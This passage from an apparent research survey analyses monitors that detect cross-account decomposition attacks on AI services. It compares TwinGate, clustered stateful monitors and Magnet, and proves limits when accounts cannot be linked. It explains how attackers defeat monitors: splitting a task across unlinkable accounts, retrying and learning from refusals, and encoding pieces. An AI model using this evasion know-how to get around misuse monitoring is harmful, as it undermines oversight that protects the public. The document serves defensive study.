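Sun and colleagues fixed these problems by removing the template, reading up to 512 tokens and using exact search. The purpose encoder then ranked requests for the relevant capabilities above ordinary requests 78% of the time, up from 47%. But it ranked attack requests above matched controls only 49.6% of the time, no better than guessing. The repaired version also blocked nothing under the two limits. Nearly every attack request and matched control had an earlier neighbour with a similarity of at least 0.999, so no threshold could separate the attacks from the controls.

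The 43% to 63% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how TwinGate would affect ordinary chat. The result after the repair is more worrying because it concerns honest users, whom the original test mostly left out. The encoder was trained to recognise purpose, but its only input was the text of a request, and an administrator and an intruder can send the same text. Retraining on programming tasks might make the similarity scores more usable, but it would not solve this problem.

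### Online stateful monitoring

The 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues is meant to catch AI agents that carry out parts of a cyberattack from different accounts. It sorts requests into clusters as they arrive, and a language model reads a cluster only when enough suspicion has built up in it.

For each request, an ordinary monitor first reads the current conversation and gives it a suspiciousness score from 0 to 1. An encoder then turns the conversation into a vector, which the system compares with the centre of every existing cluster. The system adds the request to the nearest cluster and adjusts that cluster's centre, or opens a new cluster if none is close enough. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates. Red-teamers showed that an attack could end up split between neighbouring clusters, so the system now checks several related clusters for each request.

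A second language model, the cross-context monitor, runs when the current request scores high, though not high enough for outright refusal, or when the k highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a limit. The second trigger also requires several earlier conversations to score above a minimum, so one alarming conversation can't set it off. The monitor takes the current request and the cluster's most suspicious conversations as input, then allows or refuses the request.

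#### What each request costs

Brown and colleagues give the cost of handling one request as

T = O(1) + O(dM + M log M) + qC.

The O(1) term is for the ordinary monitor, which the service would run anyway. M is the number of clusters and d is the length of a vector, so comparing the request with every cluster centre takes dM work and sorting the results takes M log M. C is the work of calling the cross-context monitor, and q is 1 if the request triggers it and 0 if not.

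Comparing a new request with cluster centres takes less computation than comparing it with every past conversation. Suppose a service has a million stored conversations in 5,000 clusters, and each vector has 1,000 numbers. Comparing the request with the centres takes about 5 million multiplications. Comparing it with every conversation would take a billion, and regrouping all the conversations from scratch would take about a million billion.

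The term qC is usually zero, but large when it is not. About 99% of traffic had a delay close to the ordinary monitor's, and the remaining 1% or so waited noticeably longer. Attackers' requests should be more common in that slow group, but so should requests from honest people whose work looks suspicious.

#### Results at two traffic levels

The attacks came from a program in which a weaker model supervises stronger ones on cybersecurity exercises, giving each a narrow part of the job. Brown and colleagues mixed the attack conversations with 10 or 100 times as many benign ones, taken mainly from records of coding agents and web tasks. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it.

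| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Benign conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | With clusters | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | With clusters | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | With clusters | 85.0% | 4.30% |

The last two rows are the most useful for a service that has decided how many attacks it must catch. At 85% recall with heavy traffic, the clusters halve how many honest conversations the service interrupts, but it still interrupts 4.3% of honest conversations, or about one in 23.

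The monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. With 100 times as much benign traffic, its slowest detections took 25.4 harmful steps by the paper's measure, compared with 37.2 for an ordinary monitor. The paper counts a missed attack as detected at its end, so part of this improvement comes from missing fewer attacks. Detection after 25 steps may also be too late, because an attack that needs only four answers would be over long before then.

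Brown and colleagues report that the advantage over the ordinary monitor persists but narrows as benign traffic grows very large. High recall also requires flagging a larger share of benign conversations. With 10 times as much benign traffic, recall of 81% to 87% meant flagging at most 3.1% of benign conversations, whereas with 100 times as much, 85% recall meant flagging 4.3%. On a large public service, the ratio could easily be far above 100 to one.

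A likely reason is that a cluster behaves like an account with a very long history. As benign requests accumulate, most of the k highest scores come from honest users, and the sum of those scores crosses a fixed limit without any attack. The service can raise the limit or make the clusters narrower, but narrower clusters are more likely to split an attack between them.

The benign conversations also provide little evidence of how the monitor would treat security professionals. They were mostly about ordinary programming and web tasks, and the monitor's policy deliberately treated the exercises' exploit tasks as forbidden. The cross-context monitor's prompt includes a warning that this policy can block legitimate defensive work. A penetration tester, who breaks into systems with the owner's permission, would probably fare much worse than the average user in the table.

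Sun and colleagues also tested a version of this design in their later study, and it blocked nothing at the setting that met both their limits. This is weak evidence against the original design, because their version used a judge model with only two billion parameters and showed it at most 400 characters of each request. Once they had removed the template, that judge gave almost every request the same score.

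### Whom the systems may join by mistake

The false positive rates in the table come from different datasets and count different things, so they do not rank the systems.

| System | What it keeps | Whom it may wrongly join | Benign traffic flagged in its own test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account record | A few numbers per account, or its messages | People who use the same account | Depends on the scoring rule |
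| IntentAlign-MiniLM with a guard model | The text and vector of each past query | People with different projects in one field | 3.5% to 14.4% of queries |
| TwinGate | Two vectors and a decision per request | People whose requests look alike in purpose | Under 0.2% of requests |
| Online stateful monitor | A centre for each cluster and its most suspicious conversations | People who work on similar systems | 1.5% to 4.3% of conversations |

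A woman organising a retirement lunch might ask for a running route to the Station Hotel shortly after a stranger has asked for a group chat that leaves out one colleague. With a bank of everybody's queries, the guard model may combine the two requests and wrongly infer that she is planning a surprise party, though it could still detect that they don't fit together because it reads the text. TwinGate has no model that reads the text, so it blocks her request if it is close enough to the stranger's.

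The online monitor's judge receives a label for each session, so it can distinguish evidence from different sessions. But its prompt tells it to treat matching evidence from several sessions as a stronger sign of misuse than repetition within one. This is reasonable when an attacker uses many accounts. It also means that two strangers doing similar work can look more suspicious together than one person who makes all the same requests.

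The reverse mistake is failing to join requests that belong together, and when it happens depends on how the system measures closeness. The account record separates one person's requests if they come from two accounts. The other systems split a project when its parts look too different, and the parts of some projects really are different.

Linking messages from strangers also makes a refusal hard to contest. A service can show a user which of her own messages led to a block, but if it blocked her because her messages resemble other people's, it can't show her the evidence without exposing their messages.

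### The privacy price of a shared history

Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* reports that OpenAI examines users' prompts to prevent misuse, using both automated systems and human reviewers. It also quotes the company as saying it focuses on patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions". Finding these patterns requires a history of interactions, and monitoring systems differ in how much history they need.

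An account-level CUSUM needs the least stored data, only a single number from which one can infer almost nothing about what a person asked. The guard model in *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* needs the text of past queries, including those that looked entirely harmless, because any of them might be a useful neighbour later. The online monitor keeps fewer conversations, but it selects the most suspicious, which are often those people would least like others to see. Its second language model then reads excerpts from them when assessing someone else.

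An advantage of TwinGate is that it can work without readable text or account names. Its vectors are still sensitive because they are designed to represent what a request says and what it might be for. If the service later needs to explain or review a block, it also has to keep the text.

Liao and colleagues list consent, retention, access control and auditing among the problems that anyone deploying their system must solve. Deletion is another problem, because when a user deletes a conversation, the service should also remove it from the bank. This is easy if the bank is a list of queries, but harder if it stores clusters whose centres each depend on thousands of conversations. TwinGate saves space by merging similar old requests into one vector, and nobody can then remove a single person's contribution.

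How long the service keeps the history matters most. A short period protects honest users, but an attacker can wait until the store no longer holds the first answers. In the *TwinGate* paper, performance held up when the store could hold only a quarter of the traffic, even with the parts of each attack spread as far apart as possible. Performance declined noticeably at 15% and collapsed at 10%.

The service would have to keep a quarter of all its traffic over the period in which an attack might take place. At 1,000 requests per second, it would handle about 2.6 billion requests in 30 days and keep some 650 million. A single graphics processor in the paper held up to 6 million before it slowed down sharply, so covering a month would take more than 100 of them for each of the two sets of vectors. A database on cheaper hardware could reduce the cost, but the loss of privacy would be the same,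 because the store would still hold a month of traces from people who had done nothing wrong.

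## What no scorer can do when accounts cannot be linked

Even if a service stored every request permanently, its records would show which account received each reply, but not whether one person with four accounts had copied four replies into one file. In their 2026 study of unlinkable identities, Sun and colleagues work out how much protection is possible without this information.

Their argument rests on the mismatch between linkable groups, which are sets of requests that a service can tell belong together, and access coalitions, which are sets of parties that can pool their answers. The service can add up evidence only within linkable groups, but whether an attack succeeds depends on the access coalition.

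### Two worlds with the same record

Suppose that on the same afternoon, four new accounts each send a different one of the four party requests (the hotel room, the cake, the group chat and the running route). The accounts could all belong to one party planner, who now has a complete plan, or to four strangers, each with only one answer. The wording, order, accounts and times are the same in both cases.

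Any rule the service applies receives the same input in both worlds, so it makes the same decisions. (If the rule uses random numbers, suppose it draws the same ones in both.) If the service allows all four requests, the planner succeeds in the first world and no harm results in the second. If it blocks the request for the running route, it stops the planner in the first world but wrongly refuses a runner in the second, and it can't find out afterwards which it did.

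A better classifier doesn't help, because it scores the same record in both worlds and so gives the same result. The same is true of embeddings, retrieved neighbours, summaries and a language model's verdict. Output checks don't help either, because the model writes its draft replies from the requests, so the drafts match too. A monitor that reads the drafts, as TurnGate does, may judge more accurately what each answer supplies, and a filter can make an answer less useful to everyone who asks for it, but neither provides evidence about who will combine the answers. Sun and colleagues prove that every signal a service can compute from its own record of requests is the same in both worlds. The proof doesn't cover evidence from elsewhere, such as a verified identity, because that could differ between the two worlds.

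This argument shows only that two such worlds can exist. One may be more likely than the other. For example, four complementary requests from four new accounts within ten minutes may well come from one person, and a service can act on that probability. To calculate a limit, Sun and colleagues need a stronger assumption.

### The limit with one attempt

The analysis assumes that, given everything the service can see, each request for the same capability is equally likely to be the attacker's. It also assumes that the attacker needs every part of a task, has no other way to complete it, and asks for each part once.

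Suppose an attacker's project needs four answers, and honest users make 10, 25, 40 and 60 requests for those same answers. The service can stop the project by withholding any one of them. Because it can't tell which request is the attacker's, it can be sure of stopping the project only if it blocks every request for that answer. Withholding the first answer blocks the fewest honest requests, 10. If the service withholds it half the time, it wrongly blocks five honest requests on average and stops half the attacks.

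With several projects, let D be the sum of these cheapest costs, and let B be the number of matched controls that the service is prepared to block on average. The lowest attack success rate that any scorer can guarantee for every project is then

attack success rate = max(0, 1 − B / D).

Suppose the service wants to stop every project with probability at least r. To stop a project, it must block at least one of the attacker's requests, and it is equally likely to block each of that request's matched controls. If every request in a project has at least d matched controls, the service therefore blocks at least r × d controls on average for that project. Adding up the projects gives B ≥ r × D, so r can't exceed B / D.

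The service can reach this limit by choosing, in each project, the answer it can block with the least disruption to legitimate users. With probability B / D it blocks every request for those answers, and otherwise it blocks none of them. It should make one random choice for all projects, because separate choices would give more chances to an attacker who is content to complete any one of them.

The benchmark built by Sun and colleagues has 91 tasks and 11,393 matched controls, and D is 1,998. Full protection requires blocking 1,998 of the 11,393 matched controls, or 17.54%. If the service can block only 1% of them, B is about 114 and the attack success rate is still 94%. The service could stop a quarter of the tasks by blocking 2.23% of the controls if it protected only the tasks with the fewest matched controls.

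### When honest users are recognisable

This limit applies when honest requests come from accounts as unfamiliar as the attacker's. If all the honest requests for a capability instead come from one established account, such as a company's IT department account, and the attacker uses new accounts, the service can block the attacker. It chooses one capability that each task requires and blocks the first request for it from any group it has not seen before.

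This rule stops all single-attempt attacks and blocks one honest request per task, or 91 of the 11,393 matched controls (about 0.80%). The requests are the same as before, and the share blocked falls from 17.54% only because the service can recognise the people who send them. The honest requests still blocked come from new customers, since the rule treats unfamiliarity as a reason to refuse.

Real traffic presumably lies between these extremes. Sun and colleagues simulated random groupings and applied the same kind of rule with a 1% allowance. The median attack success rate was 80%, with rates from 36% to 91% across the middle nine-tenths of groupings. To know how much protection is possible, a service therefore needs to measure how many of the honest people who ask for sensitive capabilities are returning customers.

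### Retries

An attacker whose request is refused can usually reword it and try again, perhaps from another account. Let R be the number of attempts allowed for each part of a task, and let β be the share of matched honest requests that the service blocks, counting retries. D becomes a share too, written d. In the hardest case above it is 0.1754. The limit is now

attack success rate = max(0, 1 − β / (d × (R − (R − 1) × β))).

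With one attempt, this reduces to 1 − β / d. For the median grouping, d is 0.0506, so a 1% allowance gives a success rate of 1 − 0.01 / 0.0506, or 80.24%. With sixteen attempts, the rate rises to 98.75%. In the favourable case with recognisable customers, the success rate is zero with one attempt, 37.09% with two and 92.10% with sixteen.

The increase comes from how the formula counts refusals. To stop a persistent attacker, the ideal defence has to refuse every retry, including those from honest users. One honest person who tries sixteen times uses up sixteen refusals, so the service can't act as often. Sun and colleagues also give the limit for a measure that counts each honest user once, and only if every attempt fails. If f is the share of such users, the limit is max(0, 1 − f / d), however many retries there are. At 1% it stays at 80.24%. This second measure may be closer to what honest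 users care about, although sixteen refusals are more annoying than one.

Practical defences have a more serious problem, because many of them judge each rewording afresh. Suppose every attempt has a 30% chance of getting through and the attacker needs four answers. With one attempt at each, the attack succeeds less than 1% of the time. With sixteen independent attempts at each, it succeeds about 99% of the time:

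(1 − 0.7¹⁶)⁴ ≈ 0.99.

An attacker can also learn what gets through from each allow-or-block decision, while the service doesn't learn whether it blocked an attacker or an honest user. In simulations, an attacker using a standard learning algorithm based only on these decisions reached a median success rate of 99.4%, compared with 47.2% for one who never adapted.

### Ten policies on 91 tasks

The benchmark measures how close actual scorers come to these limits. Sun and colleagues screened 491 synthetic cybersecurity programming tasks. A task qualified if commercial models refused it outright and a local model that refuses nothing could complete it only when given answers to its separate parts. Of the 262 tasks that qualified, 91 had at least ten matched controls for every part. Automated tests confirmed that the answer to each control supplied the same working function as the answer to the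 attack request. The evaluation also rotated which of these requests counted as the attacker's, so a policy could not succeed just by recognising certain wording.

The table gives results for one attempt on the 21 tasks kept for the main evaluation. The last column applies the two limits from the re-test of TwinGate, at most 1% of matched controls and 0.5% of ordinary requests. The exact ledger appears twice because Sun and colleagues ran it two ways.

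| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched controls blocked | Within both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Classifier based on words and characters | 94.61% | 1.32% | No |
| Granite Guardian, a safety model that scores the current request | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Clusters reviewed by a language model | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Language model with a running summary | 97.64% | 0.64% | Yes |
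| Language model with descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.44% | 1.38% | No |
| Ledger written and judged by a language model | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Ledger that matches requests to known capabilities | 93.88% | 1.42% | No |
| Exact ledger over all traffic | 0% | 22.34% | No |
| Exact ledger for each linkable group | 100% | 0% | Yes |

The best policy within both limits still let 97.64% of attacks succeed, and its small benefit seems to come from indiscriminate blocking. It blocked 0.651% of attack requests and 0.641% of matched controls. A task in this set needs about four requests, so blocking 0.65% of requests at random would stop about 2.5% of attacks, close to the 2.4% that the policy stopped. Granite Guardian blocked 0.498% of ordinary requests, nearly the maximum allowed, without stopping any attacks.

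Five of the eight scorers could recognise the relevant capabilities, ranking requests for them above ordinary requests about 97% to 99% of the time. But after Sun and colleagues removed text that only the controls shared, none of the eight did much better than guessing at ranking attack requests above matched controls.

The exact ledger makes no recognition errors, because Sun and colleagues gave it the capability that each request would supply. When applied to all traffic, it blocks any request whose answer would complete a task when added to the answers that anyone has already received. This stops every attack but refuses 22.34% of matched controls. Some of these refusals occur because the ledger must decide before later requests arrive; with hindsight, blocking about 17% of the same controls would have been enough. When the ledger is applied to each linkable group separately, no group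 completes a task, so it blocks nobody and every attack succeeds. A reference policy that was also given the identity of whoever combined the answers stopped every attack without refusing any honest requests.

The cluster-based policy and three others relied on the same small language model. A current model would probably recognise capabilities much better, which would bring those policies closer to the exact ledger. But even the exact ledger either refuses many honest users or misses attacks spread over several accounts.

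Results on 11 task families new to the defences were no better. Policies within both limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed. The language model with a running summary cut the success rate to 2.54%, but only by blocking 64.73% of matched controls. With each policy's threshold chosen in hindsight, the lowest attack success rate was 96.29% at a 1% allowance and 60.25% at 10%.

Two policies did look effective in an easier test, which Sun and colleagues ran to check that the benchmark could detect a working defence. Attacks succeeded 8.75% of the time against the word-based classifier and 0% of the time against the ledger of known capabilities. A single retry raised both rates to about 99%.

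### How far the assumptions hold

The close agreement between the experiments and the formulas is not evidence about real users. The benchmark rotates the attacker's role among matching requests, which enforces the assumption that nothing visible distinguishes those requests. Real attackers may write differently, work at unusual hours or repeat themselves. A service that can detect any such difference could do better than the limit.

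The number of matched controls is also artificial, because it depended on how many rewritten requests passed the tests (between 10 and 53 per capability), not on how many people want the capability. D depends on the part of each task with the fewest honest users. If few or no honest users need that part, the service can withhold it with little or no harm to them. Sun and colleagues kept only tasks with at least ten controls for every part, which left out the cases that would have been easiest to defend. On the unseen families, which had one control per attack request, the policy with a running summary held attack success to 40% on the first attempt, and the policy with a language-model ledger held it to 65%. After five attempts, the figures were 84% and 100%.

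Blocking a fifth of matched controls may also affect very little of a service's traffic. In one simulation, matched controls made up 0.061% of honest requests. At that share, an exact ledger that stopped every attack would refuse only 0.0155% of all honest requests, or about one in 6,500. Some services might accept that, but the refusals would fall entirely on people with a legitimate need for these capabilities, who would have a quarter of their requests refused. In another simulation, matched controls made up 4.99% of honest requests, and nobody has published the share for real traffic.

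Other choices in the benchmark could shift the numbers in either direction. All the tasks involve programming, which makes automatic tests possible but gives little evidence about biology or fraud. Each part belongs to only one task. If 80% of the parts were shared between tasks, one refusal could disrupt several attacks, and full protection would mean losing 13.41% of matched controls instead of 17.54%. The success rates also cover only tasks that the local model could finish without any defence, which excludes nearly half of those screened.

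For a service, the most important assumption in this model is that the attacker can freely open a new, unlinkable account for every request, but identity checks and fees make accounts harder to obtain.

### Why other teams report success

Several systems have caught a large share of distributed attacks. Their results are consistent with these limits, because each test included a signal that is unavailable in the harder model.

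| System | Attacks or harmful queries caught | Signal available in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet | 75.0% | All the attacker's sessions share a user ID |
| IntentAlign-MiniLM with a guard model | 59% to 77% | Honest queries belong to different tasks |
| Online stateful monitor | 66% to 87% | Parts of an attack resemble one another more than ordinary traffic |
| TwinGate | Over 76% | Honest requests do not look unsafe |

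The clearest comparison is *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026), which keeps a ledger of capabilities for each user. After every session, a language model reads the assistant's output and marks which items from an expert-written list appear there. *Magnet* merges these marks across sessions, so repeating a session should add nothing to the ledger. It flags the user once the ledger holds a set share of what some attack requires.

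On 336 scenarios, Magnet caught 75.0% of attacks, and about 95% of its flags were correct. The same language model caught 44.6% when it judged each session separately and 72.0% when it read the 20 most suspicious messages across all sessions. So most of the gain came from joining the sessions, and only a little came from the ledger.

This is almost the same design as the exact ledger for each linkable group, which let every attack through. Isak and Dressman got a different result because they explicitly assume that the attacker uses one user ID and doesn't spread the work across accounts. Their benign examples were ordinary conversations and failed attack attempts, so the test provides little evidence about honest users who need the same capabilities.

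The online monitor that Brown and colleagues published in 2026 can combine evidence from different accounts, but only if the parts of an attack leave repeated, related traces. Real attackers may well leave such traces. In the two-month test, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the testers reused variants of their attempts even when they changed accounts. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up across sessions. This is some evidence against the assumption that attack requests look just like honest ones. However, the monitor's main experiments included no matched controls, and Brown and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker can still hide evidence.

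The other two systems look for requests with a shared purpose, so they have little basis for telling a harmful request from an honest one that looks identical and seeks the same capability. Sun and colleagues designed TwinGate to work without account data, so the lack of account links can't explain its poor results in the re-test. The matched controls are a more likely reason. Liao and colleagues concede that their system's coverage would have gaps if identities were split across accounts and providers.

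Two studies of related problems suggest how much linking accounts helps. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) examines services that answer questions from a shared store of documents, and proves that k colluding accounts with n queries each can learn exactly what one user with k × n queries could. A query limit per account therefore restrains an attacker only if the number of accounts is also limited.

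*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) deals with groups of accounts that try to copy a model by querying it. Detection fell from 84% to 35% as the colluding accounts' share of the population shrank from 20% to 5%, with the size of the campaign held fixed. But when investigators already knew 30% of the colluding accounts, they could use similarities between queries to identify 96% to 100% of the full group. That test assumed they also knew the size of the campaign and could set ideal thresholds, so a real investigation would do worse. Even so, a few reliable links from payment or device data could make weak evidence from the queries much more useful.

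### The observability boundary

*When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm* (Hu and Wang, 2026) proves a related limit for multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents work on parts of one task. An attacker splits a harmful program into pieces that different agents pass along, and a monitor checks each message on its own. These pieces eventually come together inside the system, where a monitor could check them, but in a decomposition attack they come together on the attacker's own computer.

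The proof uses the total variation distance between attack messages and benign ones. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two kinds of traffic give to any set of messages. A detector flags some set of messages, so its recall and false positive rate are the probabilities of that set under the two kinds of traffic. Therefore

recall − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance.

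If the distance is 0.02 and the detector flags 1% of benign messages, it can catch at most 3% of attack messages, however powerful it is. Hu and Wang call this limit the observability boundary.

Raising an alarm if any piece looks suspicious helps only slightly. With four pieces, such a rule could catch at most 12% of attacks, and it could flag up to 4% of benign conversations. This limit doesn't apply to monitors that judge the pieces together. But if attack and benign messages look identical individually, their turn scores have the same average, so adding up the scores won't give attacks a higher total on average. The monitor then has to examine how the contents fit together.

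The experiments show the same effect. A trained detector ranked attack messages above benign ones 82% to 84% of the time when a simple split left suspicious traces in the pieces, but it did no better than guessing once the pieces looked harmless. A method that checked whether the pieces fitted together separated attack messages from benign ones perfectly.

A monitor that received every piece could still miss an attack, because the attacker had disguised the program's text. In one test of 50 attacks, a monitor that received every piece but couldn't decode them blocked none. A language model asked to reconstruct the hidden content blocked six. A gate given the type of encoding in advance blocked all 50, but Hu and Wang present it as an upper bound, since a real service would rarely know the encoding type.

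They also trained a monitor only on benign traffic, to detect when assembled text had the structure of a program. It ranked attacks above benign examples 87% of the time, but only 9% when the benign examples contained real code. A version of this monitor scored 41% on a harmful instruction in ordinary language, which is worse than guessing. Most decomposition attacks in chat would be more like this last case, because they have no program structure to detect.

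## Setting thresholds and deciding what an alarm does

Some honest people send the same requests as attackers, so a service has to decide how many wrongful flags it can accept and what happens to a flagged user.

### A budget for each account

The service should set its false positive budget per account rather than per turn, because people send very different numbers of messages. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per turn, someone who sends 200 turns in a month would have an 18% chance of at least one false flag if errors were independent. To bring that chance down to 0.1%, the service could flag no more than about one benign turn in 200,000.

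The budget also needs a time period. A scorer that flags 0.1% of accounts each month could flag up to 1.2% over a year, or fewer if it keeps flagging the same accounts.

With a budget in place, the service can find the threshold by replaying past traffic:

1. Draw a random sample of accounts and run the scorer over a month of each one's activity, starting from whatever score the account already had.
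2. Record the highest value that each account's score reached, since a single crossing is enough for a flag.
3. Read the histories with the highest peaks and remove any real attackers.
4. Set the threshold so that the budgeted share of the remaining peaks lies above it.

With 100,000 honest accounts and a budget of 0.1%, the threshold goes just below the 100th highest peak. With 100 flags, the true rate is probably between 0.08% and 0.12%. With 10,000 accounts there are only ten flags, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

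A small group can use up much of the budget. If 1% of accounts belong to security staff and the scorer flags 5% of those accounts, those flags take up 0.05% of all accounts, which is half of a 0.1% budget.

### When attackers are rare

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts and one in 100,000 belongs to an attacker. A scorer with 80% recall catches 80 of the 100 attackers. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per account, it also flags about 10,000 honest users, or 125 for each attacker caught. In general, if f is the false positive rate per account, r is recall and p is the share of accounts that belong to attackers, the number of honest users flagged per attacker caught is

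f × (1 − p) / (r × p).

Better recall barely changes this, since even a scorer that caught every attacker would flag 100 honest users for every attacker. Sun and colleagues list this dependence on the base rate of attacks as one of the established lessons of intrusion detection.

To flag only one honest user for each attacker it catches, the scorer would need a false positive rate of 0.0008%, or one honest account in 125,000. A rate that low is hard to measure. Producing ten false flags would take a sample of 1.25 million accounts, and about ten real attackers in that sample would cross the threshold too. Unless someone read the highest-scoring histories and removed the attackers, the service would overestimate its false positive rate by about a factor of two.

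A more practical way to improve the ratio is to review flagged accounts again before acting. Suppose a stronger model clears 95% of the honest accounts and keeps 90% of the attackers flagged. Human reviewers then clear 90% of the remaining honest accounts and keep 90% of the remaining attackers flagged.

| Stage | Honest accounts still flagged | Attackers still flagged | Honest accounts per attacker |
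|---|---|---|---|
| Score crosses the threshold | 10,000 | 80 | 125 |
| After closer automated reading | 500 | 72 | 7 |
| After human review | 50 | 65 | 0.8 |

If a careful review takes half an hour, the 572 accounts that reach human reviewers take 286 hours, which is less than two people's work for a month. Without the automated stage, reviewers would have to read 10,080 accounts, which would take more than 30 people.

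These clearance rates are invented. They are probably optimistic, because the first stage has already selected the honest people who look most like attackers. But a human reviewer can look for evidence outside the text, for example by asking the user what the work is for.

### Matching the response to the evidence

These ratios can be used as a rough test for any response to an alarm. If the alarm flags 125 honest users for every attacker, the response should do more good in the attacker's case than it does harm to the 125 honest users combined. Closer automated reading easily passes this test, but suspension usually doesn't, especially if the attacker can open another account.

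In Brown and colleagues' 2025 threat model, the service blocks a user once the accumulated evidence indicates misuse. A service that can respond in several ways can act on weaker evidence without doing as much damage.

| Response | Evidence that could justify it | Cost of a mistake | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer automated reading | An unusual score, even if nearly everyone flagged is honest | Another model reads private conversations | Nothing, unless the reply is noticeably late |
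| Refusing one answer | The answer would supply a dangerous missing piece | One lost answer | Which request crossed the line |
| Human review | The closer reading found no convincing innocent explanation | A stranger reads private conversations | Nothing until the service acts |
| Restricting dangerous capabilities | An attack looks more likely than not | Loss of help with one field of work | That the account is under suspicion, but not necessarily why |
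| Suspension | A reviewer found strong evidence of harmful intent | Loss of the account | That this account is finished |

Whether to refuse a single answer depends less on who is asking than on what the answer would supply. A service might reasonably withhold the last step of something catastrophic even if 99% of the people who ask for it are honest. The other responses to an alarm, such as restricting or suspending an account, depend on evidence about the account. In the example, 65 of the 115 accounts left after human review belong to attackers. That might justify restricting what all 115 can do in one dangerous field, but suspending them all would cut off 50 honest people.

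OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model that OpenAI rates as a critical cybersecurity risk, describes a similar range of responses. Accounts that reach a risk threshold may go to deeper automated review and sometimes manual review. OpenAI may then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests, invite the user to apply for verified access, restrict biology or cybersecurity capabilities, or suspend or ban the account. For accounts it considers higher risk, OpenAI can switch the model to a stricter setting that refuses most requests that have both defensive and offensive uses.

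Another option is to have a less capable model answer instead of refusing. When classifiers on Claude Fable 5 detect a request about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model answers and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic said at the June 2026 launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, including some harmless ones. A rate near that would be unacceptable for suspensions, but it may be tolerable when the user still gets an answer.

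### What a response gives away

An attacker can learn from an immediate refusal which request to change. Sun and colleagues proved that, with enough retries, an attacker can use this feedback to defeat any policy that refuses few honest requests. A notice that a weaker model has answered gives the attacker the same information.

Delaying the response to an alarm gives the user less useful feedback. If a user sends 50 requests in a day and the service restricts the account the next morning, the user gets one signal instead of 50 and can't easily tell which requests mattered. Human review takes time, so it has this effect anyway. But by then the service has answered all 50 requests, so delay can help against a campaign that lasts for weeks but not against a project that needs four answers in an afternoon. A service can combine immediate and delayed responses by refusing on the spot only those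 answers that would complete something dangerous, and delaying any action against the account.

Users may also be able to tell when their conversation is under closer review. In OpenAI's system, a classifier that detects a possible problem pauses the reply while a second check runs, and an attentive user may notice the pause.

Hiding the response to an alarm entirely would reveal the least, but honest users would then get worse answers without knowing to appeal or look elsewhere. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic announced hidden safeguards for one narrow category, help with developing frontier AI models. After heavy criticism, the company reversed the decision within 48 hours and made the switch to the weaker model visible in those cases too.

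### Making a fresh start expensive

Suspension achieves little if the attacker can start again immediately with an empty record. Sun and colleagues name several measures that could get around the limits they describe, including payment, rate limits, reputation and privacy-preserving credentials. Each either supplies evidence that isn't in the requests or makes new identities harder to obtain, but the researchers note that these measures also make access harder for honest users.

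The effect of payment depends on how often the scorer refuses. If an attacker uses a new account for every attempt, each attempt succeeds with probability a, and the project needs n answers, the expected cost at a price of c per account is

n × c / a.

At $20 an account, getting four answers costs an attacker about $267 if 30% of attempts succeed, and $1,600 if only 5% do. Either sum might deter a casual attacker but not a well-funded group. A scorer that lets through only 5% of attempts would also block most honest people who ask the same questions. A fee also shuts out people who can't afford it or have no bank card, and paying by card usually ends anonymity.

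If rate limits apply only to sensitive subjects, most honest users never reach them. The exceptions are professionals who work on those subjects all day. A limit of ten sensitive answers a week would slow a campaign that needs thousands, but not a project that needs four. An attacker who can open more accounts can also largely avoid the limit.

A reputation system gives established accounts more freedom than new ones. This approach worked against single attempts in Sun and colleagues' analysis, which assumed that customers could be recognised. It requires no identity documents, and a pseudonymous account can earn trust, but people who avoid keeping one account for privacy reasons cannot build a reputation. Trusted accounts also become targets for theft, and OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes compromised trusted identities.

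An identity check lets a service recognise that several accounts belong to one person and score them together. It doesn't show what that person intends, and several people can still pool the answers they get. A copy of an Anthropic help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* describes checks that apply to a few uses and may appear when someone tries to access certain capabilities. Limiting the checks to these uses leaves most anonymous use unaffected. But some people have no suitable documents, others have good reasons not to give their names, and stored identity documents are a target for thieves.

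Privacy-preserving credentials could reduce some of these drawbacks. An organisation checks a person's identity once and issues a cryptographic credential. The person can then prove to the AI service that the credential is valid without revealing their name. For cumulative scoring, the credential must produce the same pseudonym each time that person uses the service, or one person could appear to be many. The service could then add up evidence for each person without knowing who they are. But people without documents would still need another way to get access, attackers could borrow or steal credentials, and everyone would have to trust the organisation that issues them.

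Any measure that reliably stops suspended users from opening new accounts also makes a wrongful suspension worse, because someone banned by mistake can't replace the lost account. A service that adopts strong identity checks should therefore allow fewer wrongful suspensions than before and offer a better appeals process.

### Verified access for professionals

Verified access gives people with a legitimate professional need more freedom, so that the service can be stricter with everyone else. In the earlier calculation, the service could stop a project by withholding an answer that ten honest people wanted. If nine of them had verified access, withholding the answer from everyone else would wrongly refuse one honest person instead of ten. This works only if attackers can't get verified access or take over an account that has it.

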